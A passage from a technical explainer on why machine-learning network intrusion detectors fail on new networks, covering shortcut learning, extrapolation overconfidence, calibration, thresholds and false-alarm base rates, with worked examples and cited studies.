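z = (x − 500) / 100

p = sigmoid(2z − 3), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

With a threshold of 0.5, it flags flows whose packets average more than 650 bytes.

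| Average packet length | z | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bytes | −4.4 | 0.000008 |
| 400 bytes | −1 | 0.007 |
| 500 bytes | 0 | 0.05 |
| 700 bytes | 2 | 0.73 |
| 1,400 bytes | 9 | 0.9999997 |

If the lengths in the training data follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 300 and 700 bytes. Suppose engineers install the detector at a plant whose controllers exchange 60-byte status messages. It passes all such traffic, including any attack that uses equally short packets. At a site that sends backups in 1,400-byte packets, it flags every backup. The scores would be the same whether the traffic was harmless or malicious. The detector is also far more confident about these two lengths than about 700 bytes, which was in its training data.

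Training does not discourage this, because the loss is computed only on the training data, which contain no examples at 60 or 1,400 bytes. The network's probabilities for "attack" and "normal" must also sum to 1, so it cannot assign any probability to "unfamiliar".

Networks with hidden layers can draw much more complicated boundaries, but many also grow more confident as inputs get farther from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

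The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. Beyond some distance, αx stays within one region for good. For a detector with two outputs, the gap between them is then

gap = cα + b

where c and b are fixed numbers. Unless c is zero, the gap grows without limit as α increases. The network converts the gap into a probability with the sigmoid function, so the probability of one class approaches 1. In the one-feature example, each additional 100 bytes multiplies the odds of "attack" by e², or about 7.4.

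The result holds for almost every direction in which an input can move away from the origin. It requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Byte counts and durations nearly meet this requirement in practice, but raw packet bytes do not, since each lies between 0 and 255. Inputs with fixed limits can still become extreme after rescaling. If a yes-or-no feature is "yes" in one of every 10,000 training records, a "yes" becomes a value of about 100.

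The theorem does not determine which class the network will choose or how far an input must be from the training data before the confidence becomes extreme. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, avoid the problem because they approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. Dividing a ReLU network's outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not help, because the gap between the class scores still grows without limit.

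### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on traffic within the ordinary range of its training data if it relies on a shortcut, such as the attacker's address in CIC-IDS2017. The training loss falls whether the network uses a shortcut or a real sign of an attack. If the address is enough to classify the training flows correctly, the loss falls close to zero, and little error remains to make the network learn harder patterns.

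The kind of error a detector makes on a new network depends on the shortcut it learned. A detector that recognises attacks by one machine's address will miss attacks from another machine. One that treats a port as a sign of attack will raise false alarms if ordinary devices at the new site use that port. Coarser features do not necessarily solve the problem, as the port categories used by Hakim and colleagues showed.

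Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets for shortcuts by measuring how closely each packet field tracked the label. They sorted the suspicious fields into three groups:

- Identifiers, such as addresses, ports and the name of the server, can reveal the label directly.
- Sequence numbers and timestamps can reveal which connection a packet belongs to, because their leading digits often stay constant within a connection.
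- Technical fields, such as the TCP window size (the amount of data a machine is ready to receive), can reflect network conditions rather than what an application is doing.

The window size can change from one site to another even when the applications are the same. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a stable 100-megabit network and on a 10-megabit network with delays and lost packets. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.36 for the window size but only 0.06 for the length of the TCP data. A detector that had learned typical window sizes on the fast network could misjudge the same applications on the slow one.

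Most of the recent tests of shortcuts involve classifiers of encrypted traffic, which usually name an application or website rather than detect attacks, but use the same kinds of packet data as intrusion detectors. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Raising this share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by 33 percentage points for a simple linear classifier and 32 for ET-BERT, a large network modelled on the language model BERT. When the researchers hid addresses, ports and similar identifiers, the increase was only about 8 points, so most of the original gain came from recognising machines.

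In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues kept all flows opened by the same machine together, either in the training data or in the test data. They compared the linear classifier with YaTC and NetMamba, two other large models. The scores are macro-F1, in percent:

| Dataset | Classifier | Flows split at random | Machines kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN (applications, with and without a VPN) | Linear | 50.2 | 18.9 |
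| ISCXVPN | YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| ISCXVPN | NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| USTC-TFC (malware and normal applications) | Linear | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| USTC-TFC | YaTC | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| USTC-TFC | NetMamba | 98.7 | 75.4 |

The large models beat the linear classifier by 22 to 28 points when ISCXVPN was split at random, but by less than 5 points when the training and test sets shared no machines. USTC-TFC is closer to intrusion detection than ISCXVPN, but confusing one malware family with another counts as an error in its scores, so they do not show how much malware the classifiers would pass as normal.

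Datasets made for detecting attacks have similar problems. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) identifies several shortcuts in CIC-IDS2017 and in a dataset of encrypted name lookups, and attributes them to a lack of variety in the recordings. Networks trained on these datasets scored well on similar traffic but often did poorly on different traffic.

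### Does pretraining on more traffic help?

ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba first learn from unlabelled traffic, typically by predicting hidden bytes, and then from a smaller set of labelled examples. In principle, the first stage, called pretraining, could teach them general features of traffic that remain useful on unfamiliar traffic.

Published accuracies run up to 98%, but *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) found that most earlier studies had split their data by packet, so packets from one connection could appear in both training and testing. Zhao and colleagues instead kept each connection's packets on one side of the split and tested the models on identifying 120 websites from single packets. The earlier pretrained models barely reached 40% accuracy, and they fell below 30% when the researchers left the pretrained part unchanged and trained only a final classifier.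 A simple baseline performed as well as or better than every pretrained model, including one that Zhao and colleagues had designed.

*ProtoTab* (2026) reports that the accuracy of representative models fell by more than 20 points in recent reassessments that removed identifiers and overlap between training and test data. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) examined four pretrained models on five datasets and found that all four were inconsistently sensitive to features. Correcting the weaknesses it identified raised F1 by up to 0.35 without changing the architecture, which suggests that the training methods were part of the problem.

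One such fault is in how ET-BERT learns to predict hidden bytes. The model reads traffic in overlapping pairs, so the bytes a, b, c and d become ab, bc and cd. If training hides bc, b and c still appear in the neighbouring pairs. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* that the network can succeed by copying them and has little need to learn how different bytes relate to each other.

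Liu and colleagues corrected this by using single bytes, and they combined two pretrained networks in a model called AlignTraffic. They hid addresses and ports and never divided a flow between the training and test data. On a dataset of encrypted web traffic, AlignTraffic reached a macro-F1 of 89.2%, compared with 58.5% for the best simple classifier. It also beat an industrial classifier on traffic from two Chinese cities absent from its training data, by 0.7 points in Beijing and 4.7 in Xi'an. These results are good evidence that pretrained models can learn more than shortcuts.

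Identifiers still strongly affected the older models in the same tests. When Liu and colleagues left the identifiers in, macro-F1 rose from 60.0% to 85.2% for ET-BERT and from 74.4% to 92.9% for YaTC.

AlignTraffic's accuracy also depended heavily on the first packet of each flow. It fell from 90.4% to 61.1% when the researchers scrambled that packet's contents, but only to 89.0% when they scrambled those of the other four. In this dataset, the first packet contains unencrypted settings that the server sends when a connection opens. A change in server software could alter those settings without changing what the application does. On single packets from the same dataset, AlignTraffic scored 25.0%, while a simple classifier scored 63.7%. None of these experiments tested whether AlignTraffic can detect attacks on a new network.

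### Changes in the form of the data

Sometimes familiar traffic has an unfamiliar numerical description. Rescaling is a common cause, because the detector still uses the mean and standard deviation from its training network. In the one-feature example, suppose that packets at a new site average 1,400 bytes with a standard deviation of 50. Rescaling them with the old figures gives z values that cluster around 9. If engineers recalculated both figures at the new site, the average packet would have a z of 0 and an attack probability of 0.05.

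Recalculating is correct only if an attack is a departure from what is usual at the site. If packets above 650 bytes are dangerous everywhere, recalculating would hide the danger. Recalculating during an attack would also count the attack traffic as normal.

A change of units can have a much larger effect. Suppose flows in the training data last 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second. If a new tool reports the same durations in milliseconds, an average flow has the value 2,000 and a z of 1,998. A ReLU network can become extremely confident on inputs this far from its training data.

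Missing fields can also mislead a detector, because engineers often fill them with zeros and zero can be an unusual value. In the one-feature example, replacing a missing packet length with zero makes z −5 and the attack probability about 0.000002, so the detector would pass every flow that lacks a packet length. If the weight on z were negative, the same zero could cause alarms on all of those flows.

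Yu and colleagues measured how much of the harm comes from the zeros themselves and how much from the lost information. They replaced all IP addresses with zeros, either in the test data alone or in both the training and test data. The scores are again macro-F1, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Addresses kept | Zeros in testing only | Zeros in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT, encrypted web traffic | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
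| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points when zeros replaced the addresses only in testing, and regained nearly all of them when they also trained with zeros. These two models could therefore do without the addresses if they were trained without them. ET-BERT regained 31 points but remained 47 below its original score. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether it needed the addresses or the zeros clashed with its pretraining. These results make it more plausible that the zeros in place of WUSTL-IIoT-2021's missing TCP flags contributed to the false alarms on that dataset.

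Differences in column names can make features seem missing when the data contains them. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) compared CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with CIC-DDoS2019, a set of recorded flooding attacks. Both datasets come from CICFlowMeter, but some features have different names in each. Matching the names exactly yielded 24 shared features, while matching by meaning yielded 45. A program that matched exact names and filled the gaps with zeros would erase 21 usable features without reporting an error.

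Flow tools can also divide the same traffic differently. Suppose a sensor sends one UDP packet per second for an hour. A tool that closes flow records after 600 seconds produces six records of 600 packets each, while one that closes them after 60 seconds produces 60 records of 60 packets each. The packet rate is the same, but the duration and packet count of each record differ by a factor of ten. A detector that relies on packet counts may therefore raise an alarm when the tool's settings change, even though the sensor is behaving as before. The second tool also creates ten times as many records in which a false alarm can occur.

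### Why reconstruction error can mislead

An anomaly detector has no attack labels to turn into shortcuts, but its score has weaknesses of its own. An autoencoder turns an input x into a reconstruction x̂. Its score is commonly the sum of the squared differences between them:

E(x) = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

This score works only if the autoencoder reconstructs attacks badly, but training ensures only that it reconstructs its normal training examples well.

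A small example shows how both errors arise. Suppose that an autoencoder receives two features, the number of packets sent and the number received. In training, each flow has between 5 and 15 packets in each direction, and the two numbers never differ by more than one. A linear autoencoder with a single number in its middle layer learns to store their average and use it as the reconstruction of both. The error is then

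E = (sent − received)² / 2

| Flow | Sent | Received | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange | 10 | 11 | 10.5, 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Flood of requests, all answered | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000, 10,000 | 0 |
| New sensor that expects no replies | 20 | 0 | 10, 10 | 200 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector misses the flood and flags the harmless sensor. The flood is more than 600 times larger than anything in training, but it preserves the relation the autoencoder learned, while the sensor breaks it. A deeper autoencoder would not follow such a simple formula, but it could fail for the same reason.

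Averaging over many features can also hide an attack. Suppose that a detector averages an autoencoder's squared error over 80 rescaled features, and that the autoencoder reproduces none of the changes described here. An attack that changes one feature by three standard deviations adds 9/80, or about 0.11, to the average. A harmless software update that shifts all 80 features by half a standard deviation adds 0.25, so it looks more suspicious than the attack.

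The autoencoder can reach a low reconstruction error without learning the structure of normal traffic. YaTC's pretraining uses a related method, in which the network reconstructs hidden patches of a flow. In an example from Liu and colleagues, its error was only 0.0777, but most of the reconstructed bytes had collapsed towards the average value, which can be close to many values without reproducing any of the patterns in them.

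Identifiers can mislead anomaly detectors too. *NetVAD* (2026) notes that few studies remove addresses, ports and timestamps before training such detectors, and describes one case in which the detectors relied heavily on network-specific identifiers. If addresses remain among the inputs, a detector may flag a harmless replacement device because its address is new, and is more likely to miss an intruder who controls a machine whose address appeared in training.

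### Thresholds carried over from the old network

A detector may still score attacks higher than normal traffic on a new network but misclassify traffic because its threshold was set for the old one. Suppose normal flows score about 0.2 and attacks about 0.8 on the old network, so engineers set the threshold at 0.5. If normal flows on the new network score 0.1 and attacks 0.4, the detector misses every attack. If they score 0.6 and 0.9, it flags everything. In either case, a new threshold would separate the two groups.

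*Numerically Stabilized Regularized Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows both kinds of failure. It used logistic regression, a simple method that works like the one-feature detector above but with more inputs, so its results illustrate the problem but don't measure it in neural networks. The detectors received four features: duration, bytes in each direction and bytes per second. Each kept the rescaling figures and threshold from its training dataset. The study used CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and a dataset of harmless and malicious traffic that used DNS over HTTPS (DoH), which encrypts internet name lookups. The recall figures below were calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

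| Trained on → tested on | F1 | Implied recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 → UNSW-NB15 | 0.0004 | below 0.1% | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 → DoH | 0.0000 | about 0% | 0% |
| DoH → UNSW-NB15 | 0.02 | about 1% | 0.7% |
| DoH → CIC-IDS2017 | 0.29 | 61% | 65% |
| UNSW-NB15 → CIC-IDS2017 | 0.31 | 92% | 98% |
| UNSW-NB15 → DoH | 0.89 | 83% | 40% |

The detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 had a false-positive rate of 33% on its own network but raised almost no alarms on the other two. The one trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged nearly everything in CIC-IDS2017. Its F1 on the DoH data was 0.89, below the 0.96 it would have scored by flagging every record, because about 93% of those records are malicious.

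The study did not test whether new thresholds would have fixed these detectors. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* provides better evidence on that. It trained a random forest on normal traffic and floods from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested it on two days of recordings from CIC-DDoS2019. On both days, the forest classified almost all flows as normal, although about 97% were attacks. Its MCC was slightly below zero.

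The researcher then recalibrated the scores using labelled flows from the start of each recording, which also moved the threshold for calling a flow an attack. MCC rose from −0.08 to 0.71 on one day, when the forest had already ranked attacks well. On the other day, the forest had ranked them little better than chance, so moving the threshold could not help much, and MCC never exceeded 0.26.

### Confidence on unfamiliar traffic

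An operator may hope that a detector's confidence will at least reveal when it is out of its depth. This requires calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the detector is right. If it assigns 95% confidence to 100 verdicts, about 95 should be correct. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Researchers group verdicts by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

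where group b contains n_b of the N verdicts. If a detector assigns 95% confidence to every verdict but only 60% are correct, its ECE is 0.35.

Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, measured the calibration of logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on NSL-KDD, an old but widely used dataset. The expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.007 on traffic like the training data, but rose to between 0.170 and 0.209 on the official test data, which include attack types absent from training. On the test data, XGBoost still passed 97% of normal traffic but recognised only 8% of the attacks that seek access to a machine from outside. Many unfamiliar attacks were confidently classified as normal.

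On UNSW-NB15, where the official training and test data contain the same types of attack, the expected calibration error stayed between 0.025 and 0.068. Yet a separate classifier could tell training data from test data in both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.87 for NSL-KDD and 0.81 for UNSW-NB15. A large shift therefore need not ruin calibration, and the kind of shift seems to matter more than its size.

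A detector can still catch types of attack that were missing from its training data. Alalawi removed one type of attack at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data and tested whether XGBoost would still flag it. Recall stayed at 98% or above for six of the seven types, but fell from 90% to 40% for fuzzers, which send malformed or random input to find faults. Fuzzers were also the hardest type to distinguish from normal traffic. This fits the idea that a new attack escapes detection when it resembles normal traffic, but one exception among seven is limited evidence.

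In *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, a neural network and two tree-based detectors were trained on the earlier part of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and then classified the later part, which contained seven new types of attack. Their macro-F1 fell to about 0.02, but this exaggerates the failure, because a classifier cannot name a type of attack that was not among its training labels. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between about 0.73 and 0.83. Trees do not extrapolate in the way that Hein and colleagues describe, so distance from the training data is not the only source of false confidence. Neural networks are subject to the extrapolation problem as well as the one that affects trees.

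Recalibrating on data from the old network does not reliably help. In Alalawi's experiments on NSL-KDD, it left XGBoost's error almost unchanged and raised the random forest's from 0.170 to 0.205. Labelled data from the new environment helped far more, but most of the practical benefit came from moving the threshold. When a missed attack was weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the theoretical threshold for calibrated scores gave XGBoost an average loss of 1.65 per flow. Choosing the threshold on the new data reduced this to 0.13 without changing the scores.

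Better calibration can also give false reassurance. On the two days of CIC-DDoS2019, recalibration lowered the ECE from above 0.9 to 0.11 and 0.02, but on the first day the detector still separated attacks from normal traffic poorly.

A change in the base rate of attacks is enough to break calibration. Suppose half the training flows are attacks, and 90% of the flows that score 0.9 are attacks. If attacks make up one flow in a thousand on the new network and nothing else changes, only about 0.9% of flows with that score are attacks.

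### Which conditions lead to which error

The direction of the error depends on where the new traffic falls relative to the old boundary.

| Condition on the new network | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Normal traffic has values that indicated attacks in training | False alarms |
| A new attack closely resembles normal training traffic | Missed attacks |
| A shortcut that identified attacks is absent | Missed attacks |
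| New devices break relations that an autoencoder learned | False alarms |
| An attack preserves those relations | Missed attacks |
| Rescaling or filled-in values push most scores up | False alarms on most normal traffic |
| Rescaling or filled-in values push most scores down | Few alarms and many missed attacks |

Several of these conditions can occur at once, so a detector can miss most attacks and still raise many false alarms. Staff will soon notice if it flags nearly all traffic, but if it flags almost nothing, they may assume that few attacks are occurring.

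## When does normal traffic set off false alarms, and how many?

A detector can overwhelm its operators even if it flags only a small fraction of traffic. Attacks are a tiny share of the traffic on most networks, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% can mean a hundred false alarms for every real one. Changes in normal operation can push that rate much higher.

### Why a low rate can still be too high

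Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. With base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The term πR is the share of all traffic that is malicious and flagged, and (1 − π)F is the share that is normal and flagged. When π is tiny, most flagged traffic is normal unless F is about as small as π.

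Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records, so the base rate is 0.00002. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% only reduces precision to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

A larger network might carry 10 million flows a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. A detector with a recall of 0.99 catches 99 of them, and its false-positive rate determines the rest:

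| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000,000 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 91% |

Solving Bayes' rule for F gives the rate needed for any desired precision P:

F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate F must be about 1 in 100,000 (0.0000099). If a shift in traffic raises F from 0.1% to 30%, only about one alarm in 30,000 is real. That share would be even smaller for the detectors that flagged nearly all normal traffic on WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

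The base rate also varies from day to day. During a flooding attack, attack flows may outnumber normal ones, and most alarms will be real. On a day without attacks, every alarm is false. The number of false alarms a day is therefore more useful than precision for planning staff time.

### From a rate to an alarm budget

The number of false alarms per day is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of normal samples the detector classifies that day. A detector that checks a pump's readings every 30 seconds classifies 2,880 samples a day. If all of them are normal, it raises about three false alarms at a rate of 0.1%, and about 29 at 1%. If each takes five minutes to investigate, 29 false alarms take the staff about two and a half hours. A network flow detector that classifies 10 million normal flows a day raises 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 0.1%. Investigating those would take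 833 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour shifts.

An operator can calculate the highest acceptable false-positive rate from the number of false alarms its staff can investigate. If they can investigate 10 a day, the limit is about 0.35% for the pump detector and 1 in a million for the flow detector.

Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, did this conversion for a detector of traffic floods at the boundary between a plant and its office network. The detector combines a small recurrent neural network with a decision tree and makes 340 decisions a second. They set its threshold on one part of each dataset, to meet a budget of 1% or 0.1%, and tested it on another part. One of the datasets, CICIoT23, contains traffic from household and other networked devices.

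| Test data | Budget | False alarms an hour | Precision if 0.1% of flows are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 1% | 7,363 | 14% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 0.1% | 313 | 79% |
| CICIoT23 | 1% | 11,998 | 9% |
| CICIoT23 | 0.1% | 1,512 | 44% |

Alemayehu and colleagues recommend the 0.1% budget for CIC-DDoS2019, but it still allows 313 false alarms an hour, or about 7,500 a day. They note that grouping alarms by source or time would reduce the load.

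The detector sometimes exceeded its false-alarm budget. The 1,512 false alarms an hour on CICIoT23 imply a rate of about 0.12%. Some overshoot is expected, because a threshold that only just meets the budget on one sample of normal traffic will exceed it on the next about half the time, even if nothing has changed. With 20,000 independent normal samples and a budget of 1%, a threshold that exactly meets the budget allows 200 false alarms. Alemayehu and colleagues calculate that the threshold should allow only 176 to keep the risk of exceeding the budget to 5%.

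Real samples are rarely independent, so false alarms tend to come in runs. The pump detector's 29 daily false alarms could come from 29 separate events, or from a single disturbance that lasted about 14 minutes and triggered an alarm at every check. A single disturbance needs only one investigation if the software groups the alarms.

Correlation also makes a measured false-positive rate less certain. The detector built by Alemayehu and colleagues judges windows of 16 consecutive flows, and each window shares 15 flows with the next. The researchers estimate that 469,029 test windows from CICIoT23 carried only as much information as about 25,000 independent ones. Their range for the false-positive rate was 0.83% to 1.18% when they ignored the correlation and 0.42% to 1.74% when they allowed for it. At 340 decisions a second, the wider range means about 5,000 to 21,000 false alarms an hour.

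### Ordinary changes that look like attacks

A detector trained on an industrial network with regular traffic learns a narrow range of normal behaviour, and much of the activity outside that range is routine work.

Maintenance can set off false alarms. A contractor may connect a laptop to a pump controller, read its settings and operate valves by hand. The detector then receives connections between machines that never communicated in the training data, along with pressure changes that don't follow any familiar command. An intruder could produce the same records, so an operator would need the work schedule to tell the two apart.

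New equipment and firmware can permanently change message lengths and timing, so the false alarms continue until someone adjusts the detector. Start-up and shutdown take a process through pressures, temperatures and flow rates it rarely reaches in steady operation. The planned factory stoppages described earlier similarly produced unusual network traffic. Seasonal changes are slower, but training data recorded at a waterworks in January contains no examples of summer demand.

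Ageing sensors are harder to notice because their readings drift gradually. Suppose that a pressure sensor has a mean of 5.0 bar and a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and that the detector flags readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them raise alarms, or about eight a day at one reading every 30 seconds. Now suppose the sensor begins to read slightly high:

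| Sensor error | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27% | 8 |
| 0.1 bar | 2.3% | 66 |
| 0.2 bar | 16% | 457 |

An error of 0.2 bar is only 4% of normal pressure, but it multiplies false alarms by almost 60, even though the pump is working as before.

### Measured increases

The best evidence on drift comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but fully working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use as a test bed. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained an anomaly detector on normal operation recorded there in 2015. Their neural network represents the plant's 51 sensors and actuators as points in a graph and learns which of them influence each other. Every 10 seconds it reconstructs their readings and computes an overall error s. The detector raises an alarm when this error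 jumps:

c(t) = max(0, s(t) − s(t − 1))

Koistinen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 0.1% of the jumps in a separate stretch of normal data exceeded it. This gives roughly one false alarm every three hours, as long as normal operation stays the same.

The false-positive rate rose to around 1% on recordings from 2017, which contain six days of normal operation and no attacks, so every alarm on them is false. This amounts to three to four alarms an hour, or about 86 a day instead of nine. The same few sensors, one of them a water-quality analyser, caused alarms repeatedly. Koistinen and colleagues take this as a sign of drift, though they did not examine the signals in detail. They list wear, weather and recalibrated sensors among the possible causes. If they are right, a few drifting instruments can determine the false alarm rate for a whole plant.

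Even the original false alarm rate may be too high for industry. Koistinen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one false alarm in six months can be too many. Avoiding that would require a rate of around 1 in a million, but they had too little normal data to set a threshold for any rate below 1 in 1,000.

Some of the alarms they counted as false were also due to how the attacks were labelled. In one case, the detector reacted 15 seconds before the recorded start of an attack and correctly identified the sensor involved. Reclassifying the alarms related to neighbouring attacks removed 40% of the false positives from the process-data results.

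Moving to a different kind of network can increase false alarms more than two years of drift. *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models* (Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested three neural detectors and two based on decision trees on four datasets collected between 2017 and 2024. When the detectors moved to a different kind of network without retraining, the false-positive rate rose to as much as 0.30. Macro-F1 was still between 0.69 and 0.78, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 within single datasets. A false-positive rate of 0.30 would produce the 3 million daily false alarms in the earlier example, even though the macro-F1 scores alone might make the detectors seem usable. The tree-based detectors generally lost less performance than the neural ones.

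A very high false-positive rate can also come from how researchers prepare a dataset. When Alemayehu and colleagues tested their recurrent network on a day of CIC-DDoS2019 that it had not seen, its false-positive rate was 45%, although they had set the threshold for 1%. One file from that day, which held 45% of the normal records, was in random order. Each window in that file took its label from its last flow, so a window labelled normal could consist mostly of attack flows. They calculate that flagging every window labelled normal in that file, plus about 1.3% of the other normal windows, would produce the observed rate, and so attribute the result more to the shuffled file than to drift. The decision tree, which reads only the last flow, had a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

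### What too many alarms do to analysts

In larger organisations, alarms go to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones need action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. One lead analyst said in an interview, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", but the analysts still had to check them all.

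The 99% is one person's estimate, and it includes many alarms that were technically correct. Alahmadi and colleagues use the term "benign triggers" for alarms where the tool detects what it was built to detect, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has accepted it. One tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java that companies knew they were running. In another centre, a burst of unusual network messages came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. Anomaly detectors are especially prone to these alarms because they have no information about what the organisation has approved.

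Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms burns analysts out and eventually desensitises them, so that they stop taking alarms seriously. They recount the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which a new tool detected the malware and one team passed the alarm to a second team, which did nothing. Distrust of the tool may have contributed, but they do not establish that it did.

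The evidence conflicts on how serious a problem false alarms are. A 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant issue. Part of the disagreement may arise because some people count benign triggers as false positives and others count only faulty alarms. Only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning, so their complaints mainly concern older kinds of detection.

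Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and ships, which suggest that most people completely lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. In the example with 10 million flows, half of a detector's alarms are false at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Axelsson found no equivalent experiments on intrusion detection.

In a newer experiment, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. In 83% of their answers, the analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly. One case was a scheduled scan by the organisation's own security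 server, which looked serious unless the analyst knew what the server was for, in which case it was trivial to dismiss.

Each analyst had only six cases, so the experiment does not measure the fatigue of handling thousands of alarms. But it suggests that false alarms recur partly because an analyst who dismisses one without knowing its cause can't write a reliable rule to prevent the next.

### Raising the threshold

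Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce false alarms, but it can make the detector miss attacks. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for normal traffic and 3 for attacks. A change in normal operation then raises the normal scores by 1 but not the attack scores.

| Situation | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
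| Before the change | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| After the change, same threshold | 3.09 | 1.8% | 46% |
| After the change, higher threshold | 4.09 | 0.1% | 14% |

The operator restores the old false alarm rate but loses more than two thirds of the detections. On a dashboard that shows only the number of alarms, the problem would appear solved. Even before the change, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have required a threshold of about 4.26 and reduced recall to 10%.

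Raising the threshold causes fewer additional missed attacks when attacks differ clearly from normal traffic, as floods do in the datasets that Alemayehu and colleagues used. Lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increased the share of missed attacks only from 0.08% to 0.11% on CIC-DDoS2019, and from 0.35% to 0.50% on CICIoT23. An operator who mainly fears floods can therefore use a strict threshold, at least while traffic resembles that in the datasets.

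The trade-off was much worse when Koistinen and colleagues gave their detector only flow records from SWaT. With the threshold that maximised F1, it detected 36 of the 41 attacks in the 2015 data but also flagged 88% of normal intervals. When the false-positive rate was held to 0.1%, it detected nine attacks, and its alarms pointed to the wrong controllers. The researchers concluded that it had found those nine by chance.

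With readings from the plant's sensors and actuators, the stricter setting detected 20 attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the other detected 15 at 0.4%. This was possible because the two settings used different scores, and a better score can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. The stricter setting's score responded to sudden jumps in the error, while the other's responded to the size of the error.

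Koistinen and colleagues also tried to correct for the drift by resetting the 2015 detector's threshold with normal data from 2017. On recordings from 2019, the false-positive rate stayed low as intended, but the detector no longer found attacks effectively. They suspect the plant's configuration had changed, which a new threshold cannot correct for.

### Detectors built on physical rules

Not every detector needs to learn what normal operation looks like. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, describe Water Defense, a detector for SWaT based on rules that engineers derived from the plant's design. Some rules apply only in certain states. If an inlet valve is open, for example, the flow meter behind it should register water. Others always apply, such as the balance of water in a tank:

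x(k + 1) = x(k) + α(inflow − outflow)

Here x(k) is the water level at time k, and α converts a flow rate into a change in level using the tank's dimensions. The detector compares the level this equation predicts with the sensor's reading, and raises an alarm if the average difference over several readings exceeds a threshold. If the level should have risen by 40 millimetres according to the flow meters but the sensor shows no rise, something is wrong with the equipment or the data.

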